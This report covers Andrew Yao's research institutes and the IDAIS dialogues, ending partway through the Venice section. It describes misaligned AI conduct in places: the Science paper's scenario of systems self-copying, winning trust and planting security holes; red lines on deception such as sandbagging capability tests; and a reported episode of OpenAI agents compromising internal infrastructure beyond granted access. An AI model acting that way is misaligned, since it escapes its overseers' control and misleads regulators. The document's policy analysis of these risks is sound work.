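# Andrew Yao's research institutes and work on international AI safety

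## Yao's career and the institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, Yao Qizhi) is a Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2000. He taught at American universities for almost thirty years, moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004, and now heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), its College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. He has also become one of the more prominent scientists warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. His position is unusual because he trains people who build Chinese AI, has received written praise from China's president, and also signs statements with Western colleagues asking governments to restrain the technology. It is less clear whether that position has given him any influence over policy.

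The joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists and governance experts from China and the West. Yao convened the first in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio (also a Turing Award winner), Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. By April 2026 there had been five meetings. Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogues, in which unofficial experts can speak more freely than diplomats but cannot bind their governments. A central worry at the meetings is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

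### The theoretical work

Yao started out in physics. He comes from Shanghai, grew up in Taiwan and took a doctorate at Harvard in 1972. He credits his wife, the computer scientist Frances Yao, with introducing him to algorithms, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. A second doctorate, in computer science, followed at Illinois in 1975, then posts at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and from 1986 a chair at Princeton. (The dates are from his official CV, Tsinghua IIIS's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*.)

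According to the Tsinghua Center for Quantum Information, Yao's Turing Award recognised his work on communication complexity, pseudorandom numbers and cryptography. Communication complexity, which dates from a 1979 paper, is the study of how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the data. Suppose each has an n-bit file and they want to check whether the files are identical. To be certain, they need to exchange about n bits in the worst case. If they can toss coins and accept a tiny chance of error, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough.

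A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string meant to pass for random. Programmers used to judge such strings with a battery of statistical tests. In 1982 Yao set a much stricter standard, under which no efficient test can tell the generator's output from real coin tosses. Formally, for every efficient test T, the gap |Pr[T(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[T(r) = 1]| must be negligible, where G(s) is the string generated from seed s and r is a truly random string of the same length. There are infinitely many tests, but Yao showed that if no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance, the string passes all the others too.

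A third result, from 1977, is the min-max principle, which Ling, in *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship*, calls a basic technique for reasoning about randomised algorithms. It states that the best randomised algorithm's expected cost on its worst input equals the best deterministic algorithm's expected cost on the hardest probability distribution of inputs. To prove a limit on how well randomised algorithms can perform, researchers can therefore choose a hard distribution and study deterministic algorithms on it, which is usually much easier.

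All this work produces statements about every possible algorithm or attacker, including those nobody has thought of. The best-known example is the millionaires' problem, from Yao's 1982 paper "Protocols for Secure Computations". Two millionaires want to know who is richer, neither will reveal a fortune to the other, and there is no third person whom both trust. Say Alice has i million and Bob has j million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has a public-key cipher: anyone can encrypt with it, and only Alice can decrypt. Then:

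1. Bob picks a large random number x and encrypts it, which gives k. Bob sends Alice the number k − j + 1.
2. Alice decrypts ten numbers in a row, from k − j + 1 to k − j + 10. The j-th of these is k itself, so it decrypts to x. The other nine give gibberish, and Alice cannot tell which is which.
3. Alice picks a random prime p and keeps only the remainder of each result on division by p. She leaves the first i remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob the list along with p.
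4. Bob looks at the j-th entry. If it matches the remainder of x, then j is at most i and Alice is at least as rich. If it is off by one, Bob is richer. He tells Alice the result.

Alice has seen a single number that looks random whatever j is. Bob cannot decrypt the other nine numbers, so he cannot tell which of them Alice changed. The prime prevents him from encrypting each entry himself and comparing. Cryptographers use "provable guarantee" to mean an argument that anyone who could learn more than the answer from these messages could also break the cipher. The guarantee depends on the cipher being secure and, in this simple version, on both players following the steps, since Bob could lie at the end. Under those conditions, it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

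Nobody can offer comparable guarantees for a large AI model. Developers test it on many inputs and hope it behaves similarly on the rest. Yao drew this contrast in July 2025, arguing in an interview for Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design.

### Tsinghua, the Yao Class and IIIS

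Yao left Princeton in June 2004 and started at Tsinghua that September. He explained his reasons in 2020 to Kankan News, a Shanghai broadcaster. He recalled that about twenty years earlier, America's top five computer science departments had only a handful of ethnic Chinese professors. It also pained him that Chinese students who were first-rate when they left school seemed to finish university four years later feeling inferior to graduates of the best foreign universities.

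Kankan News also dates Yao's renunciation of US citizenship to 2004. That is probably too early, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences admitted him as a foreign member that year and as an ordinary member only in 2016.

His first project at Tsinghua was an undergraduate programme in computer science, known as the Yao Class, which he founded in 2005. It began with a handful of courses and grew as he hired staff. The core courses are all taught in English. Tiancheng Lou, a student in the first intake, remembered MIT textbooks and several courses that Yao taught in person. Danqi Chen, who entered in 2008, said the theory courses were roughly at the level of graduate courses abroad. Both were writing for a recruitment brochure, Tsinghua University's *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* (2019), so their accounts may be favourable. There is better evidence of the programme's quality from 2022, when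 three undergraduates won the best student paper award at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It was a first for undergraduates from China. Their paper was about the exact complexity of pseudorandom functions, which are closely related to the generators that Yao had defined forty years before.

Yao added a class in AI in 2019 and one in quantum information in 2021. In August 2022 the institute merged all three classes into one Yao Class with three tracks, and students now choose a track at the end of their first year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's annual report, *交叉信息院 2022年报*.

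The teachers for these classes come from IIIS, the research institute where Yao is dean. IIIS seems to have been founded in January 2011, according to Tsinghua's own pages, though some accounts say 2010. Tsinghua University's *Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences* (2021) gives the January date, Yao's CV lists him as dean from that month, and the institute shared an inauguration ceremony with its new Center for Quantum Information on 15 January 2011.

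IIIS began with theoretical computer science and now also works on quantum information and AI, with applications in finance, healthcare and manufacturing. The institute counts more than thirty senior recruits from overseas among its faculty. Its funding comes from several sources. According to the contents of Tsinghua IIIS's *交叉信息院年报2016* (2017), in 2016 the institute unveiled a development fund, a financial technology laboratory with Ant Financial and a quantum network laboratory with a private company, and began a national key project on quantum computing with trapped ions.

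The quantum centre arguably has the most distinctive results. Tsinghua IIIS's *交叉信息院 2023 年报* reports that the physicist Luming Duan's group there built a quantum memory with 225 storage cells and entangled 25 quantum interfaces with one another. So for about its first decade, the institute worked mainly on theory and physics but also did machine learning, and AI safety had no obvious place in it.

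### The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

In 2018 Yao began setting up institutes outside Beijing. TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) credits him with four AI institutes across China since that year. One is probably the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Core Technology. Tsinghua founded it with the city of Xi'an in 2018, according to Yuan's *Xi'an Jiaotong University sets up Turing Research Center for Interdisciplinary Information Science*.

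Of Yao's institutes, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute matters most for AI safety. He founded it in 2020, and it bears his given name. He told Kankan News that within ten years it would stand comparison with the world's top five research institutions in computer science and AI. He offered to sign a *junlingzhuang*, the pledge with which a general in old China accepted punishment if he failed, and promised to retire if the institute fell short by 2030. He said he chose Shanghai because its officials respect scientists and get things done without many rules, and because scientists need resources and tolerance to achieve something. In the same interview, he was already arguing that designers of very capable machines would need "a mathematical method" to keep them from harming people.

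Qi Zhi's sources of funding are only partly clear. The Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission lists it among the city's 36 registered "new-type R&D institutions", whose performance the city evaluates. The commission also describes a scheme that gives research bodies of this kind three to five years of stable funding, with a budget and a list of prohibited expenses. It gives no figure for Qi Zhi, and it is uncertain whether the scheme covers the institute. The city is still probably the main source of its budget, given the institute's status and Yao's remarks about why he went to Shanghai. Qi Zhi also works with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto on privacy-preserving computation, autonomous driving, computer architecture and medicine. The commission says a camera-based driver-assistance technology from this work is already widely used.

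The tie to IIIS is plainer, because the two institutes share many of their people. Yao's plan in 2020 was for members mainly from Tsinghua, joined by others from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Tongji universities. The principal investigators whose 2025 papers the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute lists on its home page fit that plan. At least ten of them also appear among the faculty of Tsinghua IIIS:

| Field | Principal investigators with posts at both institutes |
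|---|---|
| Robotics, vision and reinforcement learning | Jianyu Chen, Yang Gao, Yi Wu, Huazhe Xu, Li Yi |
| Cryptography | Yilei Chen, Yifan Song |
| Systems, data science and online platforms | Wei Xu, Zhixuan Fang |
| Machine learning | Yang Yuan |

Song works on secure multiparty computation, the field that grew out of the millionaires' problem. Qi Zhi looks much like a Shanghai branch of IIIS in its research staff, though it has some local researchers and its students are increasingly local. In September 2025 Qi Zhi launched the "SQZ Future Scholars" programme for doctoral students, whom it trains jointly with Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tongji, East China Normal and ShanghaiTech universities. It has also asked the education ministry for its own doctoral quota.

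### The College of AI and the safety research

In April 2024 Yao became the first dean of Tsinghua's new College of AI. According to People's Daily Online, the college has two priorities, the basic theory and architecture of AI, and "AI + X", which combines AI with other fields. Its stated aim is to build a home-grown base for top talent and original research. The college's *Research Groups* lists one group that covers AI theory, generative AI and "safety and alignment of large models". Alignment here means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend.

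Safety now has a formal, though shared, place at Tsinghua. It is harder to see in Shanghai. The Qi Zhi Institute was the local partner for the July 2025 IDAIS meeting, and two of its principal investigators, Tianxing He and Wei Xu, have signed IDAIS statements. Both had work at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a main venue for research on language models. Xu came to the subject from distributed systems and financial data, after two and a half years as an engineer at Google. The institute's public list of papers gives venues but not topics, so it is a poor guide to how much of the two researchers' work is about safety. The Shanghai commission does not include safety among the fields it highlights for the institute.

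The clearest case of interest in AI safety at IIIS is Kaifeng Lyu, who graduated from the Yao Class in 2019 and went to Princeton for a doctorate. The institute recruited him as an assistant professor from autumn 2025, and his stated interests are machine learning theory, optimisation and AI safety. Another Yao Class graduate, Yi Wu, has a personal link to IDAIS through Stuart Russell, who supervised his doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Wu then spent a year at OpenAI. His link to Russell helps explain how the two circles know each other more than it explains what the institute studies.

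Of the ten papers that Yao's CV lists as recent, six are about getting language models to reason better, mostly in mathematics. This is ordinary capabilities research, although the work on automated theorem proving might one day help to supply the guarantees that Yao finds missing. Two others concern catastrophic risk. One is the policy paper on extreme AI risks that he wrote with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others for *Science* in 2024. The other, also from 2024, describes a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Firms that make DNA need to check that no customer is ordering pieces of a dangerous pathogen, but customers don't want to show their designs, and a public list of dangerous sequences would help people who want to cause harm. The system does the check while keeping both the designs and the list private, using the same idea as Yao's millionaires' problem. Of the ten papers,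 this is the closest to safety engineering in Yao's original style, though it deals with biology rather than AI.

### Companies, a fund and a letter

The effect on industry is easier to document. Former students founded Megvii, an AI software company, and Pony.ai, which makes self-driving vehicles. Tiancheng Lou, from the first Yao Class, is a leading figure at Pony.ai. In 2022 the South China Morning Post put the peak value of start-ups by Yao's students at more than US$12 billion. The graduates also help one another. Hu Yuanming, who graduated from the class in 2017 and started a computer graphics company, took advice from Lou and from Megvii's Tang Wenbin. His company also found hiring easier than most small firms do. It is unclear how much of this is due to Yao. Tsinghua gets the best school-leavers in China, as Yao often points out, and many of them would have done well in any programme.

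In September 2020, *China's First Turing Award Winner Starts Fund to Invest in AI, Blockchain* (Liao, 2020) described a planned venture capital fund for early-stage companies in AI, blockchain and quantum computing, with a first phase of US$500 million to US$1 billion. Tsinghua would be a limited partner, an investor with no say in management, and some IIIS researchers would help run the fund. Yao would advise on technology but stay out of fundraising and daily business. The report relies on unnamed insiders describing plans, so the sums are best read as a target.

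In June 2024 Yao wrote to Xi Jinping about his twenty years in Beijing and his wish to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Xi replied that Yao had "transformed your love for the country into actions to serve it", praised his teaching and research, and urged him to find further ways to train innovative talent and to help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Neither man mentions AI safety in Ling's account of the exchange, although Yao had by then signed two IDAIS statements.

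## From Ditchley Park to the Beijing red lines, 2023 to 2024

### The meeting at Ditchley Park

Yao and the three other conveners held the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised it. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) names two partners: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell heads at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts frank conversations between people on opposite sides of political divides. The scientists wanted to reach a shared view of the risks and have governments hear it.

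CHAI published the scientists' statement on 31 October, a day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* mistakenly places the scientists at Bletchley instead of Ditchley Park. The organisers now call the Ditchley meeting IDAIS-Oxford, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's page on the series, lists Yao among the IDAIS-Oxford signatories.

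Nineteen people signed the statement, including four who worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI). The English and Chinese versions differ in at least one place. In the English version, AI "may pose" an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese version uses *jiang* (将), "will". This may just be loose translation, but the Chinese signatories evidently did not ask for softer wording in the Chinese version.

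The signatories wanted governments to make registration compulsory for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. Governments would also monitor large data centres and track accidents. Independent auditors would check the most advanced developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because a developer who keeps getting them wrong probably doesn't understand its own model.

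The harshest demand concerned red lines, things that no AI system should be allowed to do or be capable of. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. A model is a file, so switching off one server achieves little while the same file runs on another. A company can find the copies if it has kept the file to itself, but after a public release nobody knows where they all are, and a register covers only those who sign up. The signatories asked governments to work together to create this shutdown capacity, so they presumably knew that it didn't exist.

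Before releasing a system, developers would also have to convince regulators that it would not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to do this during training too. Russell said that otherwise "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao more mildly called for people to "work together as a global community". No one at Ditchley, including Yao, specified what the red lines were.

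### The paper in *Science*

The fullest reasoning for these demands is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The preprint came out in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. Six of the nineteen Ditchley signatories are among the paper's 25 authors.

They started with the speed of progress. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these figures imply that effective computing power was growing roughly tenfold a year, though the authors didn't make this calculation. The algorithm figure comes from a study of computer vision and may not carry over to language models. Companies had enough cash to make their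 largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and AI was already speeding up parts of AI development, such as programming and chip design. The authors saw no reason for progress to stop at human level. They concluded that people should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas within the current decade or the next.

Capable AI could become an extreme risk through autonomy. Companies want systems that pursue goals on their own, and no one knows how to ensure that those goals are the intended ones. A reward signal only approximates what the developer wants, so a system may learn to earn the reward without doing what the developer intended. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue a different goal in a new situation. A skilled system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money,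 copy itself across servers like a computer worm, and plant security holes in the code it writes.

AI might not need to scheme to gain control. Companies and armies that pay people to check every AI decision will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, so under enough competition they may hand over control one task at a time.

Even if each step is possible, the whole sequence may be unlikely, and the authors give no probability for it. They argue instead that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. That seems right for research and for informing governments. It is less obvious for the stronger measures, since halting useful systems does real harm if the danger turns out to be small.

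Their research agenda has nine items. Five of them need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI:

- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output
- making behaviour predictable in unfamiliar situations
- understanding how models work inside
- reducing bias and taking in the values of the many populations that AI will affect
- dealing with failures that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that seizes control of its own reward

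The other four are meant to help governments manage the risk, or to limit the damage if that fails. They are tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model is inclined to use them, assessment of risk in its social setting, and defences against misuse. The paper concedes that a capability test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that the ability is missing, because it may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Rules based on red lines therefore need wide safety margins.

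The paper's central governance proposal is a set of rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can support the same law, since those who expect slow progress also expect the strict rules to stay off. Regulators would need expertise and money. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, contrasts the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Outside auditors would get deep access to models from the start of development. Developers would have to demonstrate safety through safety cases, which the Venice meeting later took up, and would be liable for harm they could have foreseen. For exceptionally capable systems, the paper calls for governments to be ready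 to license development or stop it. Until such laws exist, it calls for companies to publish "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they will take if their models show particular dangerous abilities.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Yao's work. He is the third author, after Bengio and Hinton. Tsinghua University introduced its Chinese translation as a paper led by three Turing Award winners, Yao among them, but it had an obvious interest in presenting the paper that way. The Oxford press release lists him as a notable co-author but quotes eight of the others and not him. It gives two younger researchers, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, as the contacts for interviews, so they may have done much of the coordinating. Another small clue comes from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research where Bengio and colleagues announced the paper. Someone had asked about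 listing a co-author, apparently the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before publication. The person who replied recalled, with some hesitation, that the other authors had not had another round of approval for the final edits either. Yao's name on the paper is good evidence that he agrees with its argument, but weak evidence that he originated any of it.

### A third of the budget

The paper estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Ditchley signatories had already made much the same call, and the Beijing signatories repeated it.

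The two numbers measure different things. The first is a share of publications, which is a poor guide to spending, especially at companies that keep much of their research private. Nobody explains how they arrived at the second. Bengio and colleagues describe one-third as comparable to what goes into capabilities, while Gillian Hadfield, a law professor in Toronto and a co-author, called it the minimum in the press release.

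Some signatories individually asked for less than a third. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the organisation Concordia AI, HongJiang Zhang argued in March 2024 for at least 10 or 15%. He pointed out that makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95% of their research money on safety. Ya-Qin Zhang also proposed less than a third. The one-third figure looks more like a starting point for negotiation than the result of a calculation. It would also be hard to audit, because work on robustness makes a model more useful as well as safer, and a company could get some way towards a third by relabelling existing work.

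### Five red lines in Beijing

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of red lines, which the Ditchley meeting had not. BAAI hosted it at a hotel by the Summer Palace in Beijing together with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI. Twenty-four people signed the list, including Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and to company heads such as Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm, but it doesn't name them or mention any promises.

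The lines themselves are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The red line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the restriction applies to what a system is able to do, a model could cross the line without ever having copied itself.

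The line on power seeking differs because it applies to behaviour. It says that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Almost any useful agent gains some power as it works, even if only a password or a larger budget, so "unduly" has to separate acceptable gains from unacceptable ones. It could mean more than the task requires, more than the user authorised, or more than is good for society. These readings can conflict. A trading system that makes its owner very rich has stayed within its task and instructions, but some people would still call the result undue. The line also seems to miss the quieter danger, described in the *Science* paper, that people will hand over control voluntarily.

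The red line on weapons covers systems that would "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that would breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The signatories didn't give a baseline for measuring the increase. A model might help a chemistry student a great deal and a state laboratory hardly at all. The baseline could be what a person can do with only a library, with a search engine, or with last year's AI. If it is last year's AI, a series of models could each add too little to count as substantial but together add a lot.

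The cyberattack red line again limits what systems are able to do. No system should be capable of autonomously carrying out attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories did not specify how large a loss counts as serious. Because the line covers only attacks carried out "autonomously", it also excludes a model that helps a human hacker through every stage of an attack, however much damage the hacker does.

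The last red line, on deception, is defined by the other four. It forbids a system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines". This is narrower than the heading suggests. A chatbot that flatters users or invents references doesn't break it, but a model that deliberately does badly in a test of its hacking skill might. Any gap in the other lines also affects this one. Regulators can't say that a model misled them about "substantial" help with weapons, for example, until they have decided what counts as substantial. In practice the other lines also depend on this one, because if a model can hide its abilities, a test that finds no dangerous ability in weapons or cyberattacks is weak evidence that it has none. So regulators would need to check for deception first.

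### How the signatories wanted to enforce them

Enforcement would begin with national governments, which would immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let them see the most advanced AI in their territory and block dangerous models. National regulators would then adopt requirements aligned across countries.

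The pressure to comply would come from trade, since a country would need to pass an international audit of its rules against the global standard to have access to world markets. This audit is separate from the audits of companies that the Ditchley signatories wanted. Trade pressure might work well on a small country that hopes to export AI. It is harder to picture it working on the United States or China, because other countries would have to shut out one of the two largest AI producers. It would also put little pressure on a laboratory that uses a dangerous system only internally and sells nothing made with it.

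Finally, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories suggested thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The last two are the kind of guarantee that Yao finds missing in AI. That leaves testing, which has the weakness that the *Science* paper describes.

### A test case: AI agents doing AI research

The self-improvement red line is now the easiest to test against real events. In October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also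 changed what they delegated over those months, which may explain some of the rise. The agents' performance also varies by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 75% failure rate on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

The signatories' definition of self-improvement includes making new systems of equal or greater ability, and the agents are at least contributing to that. When OpenAI's researchers discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

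Did they do so without "explicit human approval and assistance"? OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, says that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. So people approve the project but not each step. They could hardly approve each step, since for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averages four or more.

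The requirement for assistance is trickier to apply. Read strictly, the wording requires both human approval and human assistance, so a system that improves itself with approval but no assistance crosses the line. Nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks now fit that description. But finishing a task falls far short of producing a new model, and people still help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

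On this evidence, OpenAI's agents have probably not crossed the line, because they can't yet build a better model without people, and people approve the main decisions. That assessment is of the whole project, and someone who judged task by task could reasonably say that the agents crossed the line some time ago. The rule on copying is also ambiguous. OpenAI's agents routinely start other agents to help them. If a new running instance counts as a copy, this routine practice is a breach unless general permission is enough. The signatories were presumably thinking of a model that escapes to other people's servers, but they didn't specify this.

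People close to the dialogues noticed the gap early. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, several of whom worked at the Safe AI Forum, wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They proposed two thresholds that do without the idea:

- Agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering when losing them would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers.
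- Agents can dramatically accelerate dangerous progress when they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

OpenAI has since asked its staff a question much like the first of these. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is not far below half, though the comparison is rough because the question was hypothetical and worded differently. No published evidence suggests that the second threshold is as close.

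The September report also describes an episode that is hard to classify under the Beijing list. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure, gaining access that nobody gave them. This could be an "undue" increase in power or a careless way of finishing an assignment, depending on the agents' aims, which the list's wording doesn't help anyone establish. OpenAI briefly shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. In August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might have "critical" cyber capabilities. The model kept running there, whereas the Ditchley signatories would have wanted every copy shut down if this counted as crossing a line. In the week after the August restrictions, computing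 power for Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so a rule that stops one model may do little to slow a laboratory down.

### Whether the lines are realistic

Some observers thought from the beginning that the red lines were hopeless. Nine days after the meeting, Eugene van der Watt called them a "wish list" in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) and suspected that AI had already crossed several or was about to. He expected coding tools to improve themselves soon, and thought China and the Western powers were surely using AI for weapons design and cyberattacks. He also wrote that Microsoft's Copilot had said people should worship it, and that Claude 3 Opus had shown signs of recognising a test, so people might not notice if a model hid its intentions.

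The Copilot example is weak because a chatbot's boast isn't an action to gain power. The point about coding tools has held up well. The suspicion about governments is the most damaging, even without evidence for it, because the signatories' plan relies on governments to police AI but doesn't explain how they would police their own militaries. Van der Watt also noted that nobody like Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took part. LeCun considers the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". The consensus was therefore among people who were already worried, or at least willing to sign.

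Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance both signed the statement. Concordia AI considered this notable because neither had voiced much concern about such risks before. But the statement has no binding requirements, so signing it did not commit their companies to anything.

The signatories answered the charge that the red lines were unrealistic by writing that keeping AI behind them "is possible", given a concerted effort on both regulation and technical safety. They pointed to the Cold War, when scientists and governments of hostile countries cooperated to avoid nuclear war. In the Oxford press release, Russell replied more bluntly to companies that find regulation too hard to satisfy, saying that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies do. That is a fair answer to complaints about cost, but it doesn't help a regulator decide what "unduly" means.

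The signatories conceded more about the red lines' vagueness than their critics noticed. They called for methods to "operationalize" the lines, or turn them into tests, before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them, so they knew the wording wasn't ready for use. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, said he found "remarkable agreement" on AI safety there, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). Vague wording probably made that agreement easier, as it often does in diplomacy. But the tests were supposed to be ready before the risk arose, and the ones for self-improvement are late.

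The idea of red lines has since spread well beyond the dialogues. *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding global rules by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance. These bans limit what people do with AI, and a government can at least tell whether it is obeying them.

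## Venice, Shanghai and London: verification, deception and misuse, 2024 to 2026

The Beijing signatories had agreed on what AI systems should never do but had only outlined how to enforce those limits. The third meeting, which the Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, focused on enforcement. According to a press report reprinted by Portside, the dialogues were a rare venue for Chinese and Western scientists at a time of tense competition between their governments.

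IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 31 signatories of the Venice statement. About half were scientists or engineers, including Yao, Bengio, Hinton, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. The rest came mostly from law, policy and administration. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a senior official of Singapore's media and technology authority also signed.

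It is unclear whether Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice. He attended the meeting and convened it with Yao, Bengio and Russell, but his name is missing from the list of signatories. FAR.AI's page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, labels him a Venice signatory, but its labels are unreliable because it marks only Fu Ying as a Shanghai signatory. The list is the better source, though he may have been left off it by mistake.

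On the second day, the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), mentions "former heads of state", but Robinson is the only one the organisers name. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) also lists the head of the European committee that drafts AI standards, and notes that Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Yi Zeng joined remotely. In the press release, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in making policy, but he didn't name a specific policy.

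### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, when people benefit from it whether or not they paid and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Countries tend to spend too little on such goods because most of the benefit goes to others. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) applied the term to AI safety because the risks are global. If a laboratory in one country loses control of a model, people everywhere may suffer, so each government has a reason to want its rivals' models to be safe too.

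The Ditchley statement that CHAI published had already used the term. The Venice signatories added a request that states "carve out" safety as a field of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. A government that treats all AI research as part of a contest will probably restrict safety research too.

Sharing safety work is difficult because safety and capabilities overlap. A more reliable model is also a better product and possibly a better weapon, and a rival who sees the results of a test for dangerous abilities learns what the model can do. Incident reports and ways of checking each other's claims seem easier to share, and much of the Venice statement is about them.

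### Preparing for an emergency

The first of the three Venice proposals calls for each state to set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI accidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would write a global contingency plan together. If one of them learned that a model had copied itself to servers in four other countries, it would already know from the plan whom to call and what the others had promised to do.

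An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, which are warning signs that states agree in advance will trigger action. The signatories wanted states to agree on all this "regardless of their development timescale", that is, without first settling when very advanced AI will arrive. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime that could prevent the development of models posing a global catastrophic risk.

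They didn't propose specific tripwires or say who could order a shutdown abroad. They again suggested using market access to make states comply, which is no more likely to work on the United States or China than it was in the Beijing version.

### One model's path through the safety framework

The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, is the most detailed. It could apply, for example, to a model that a company is training as a general assistant and that is getting good at biology.

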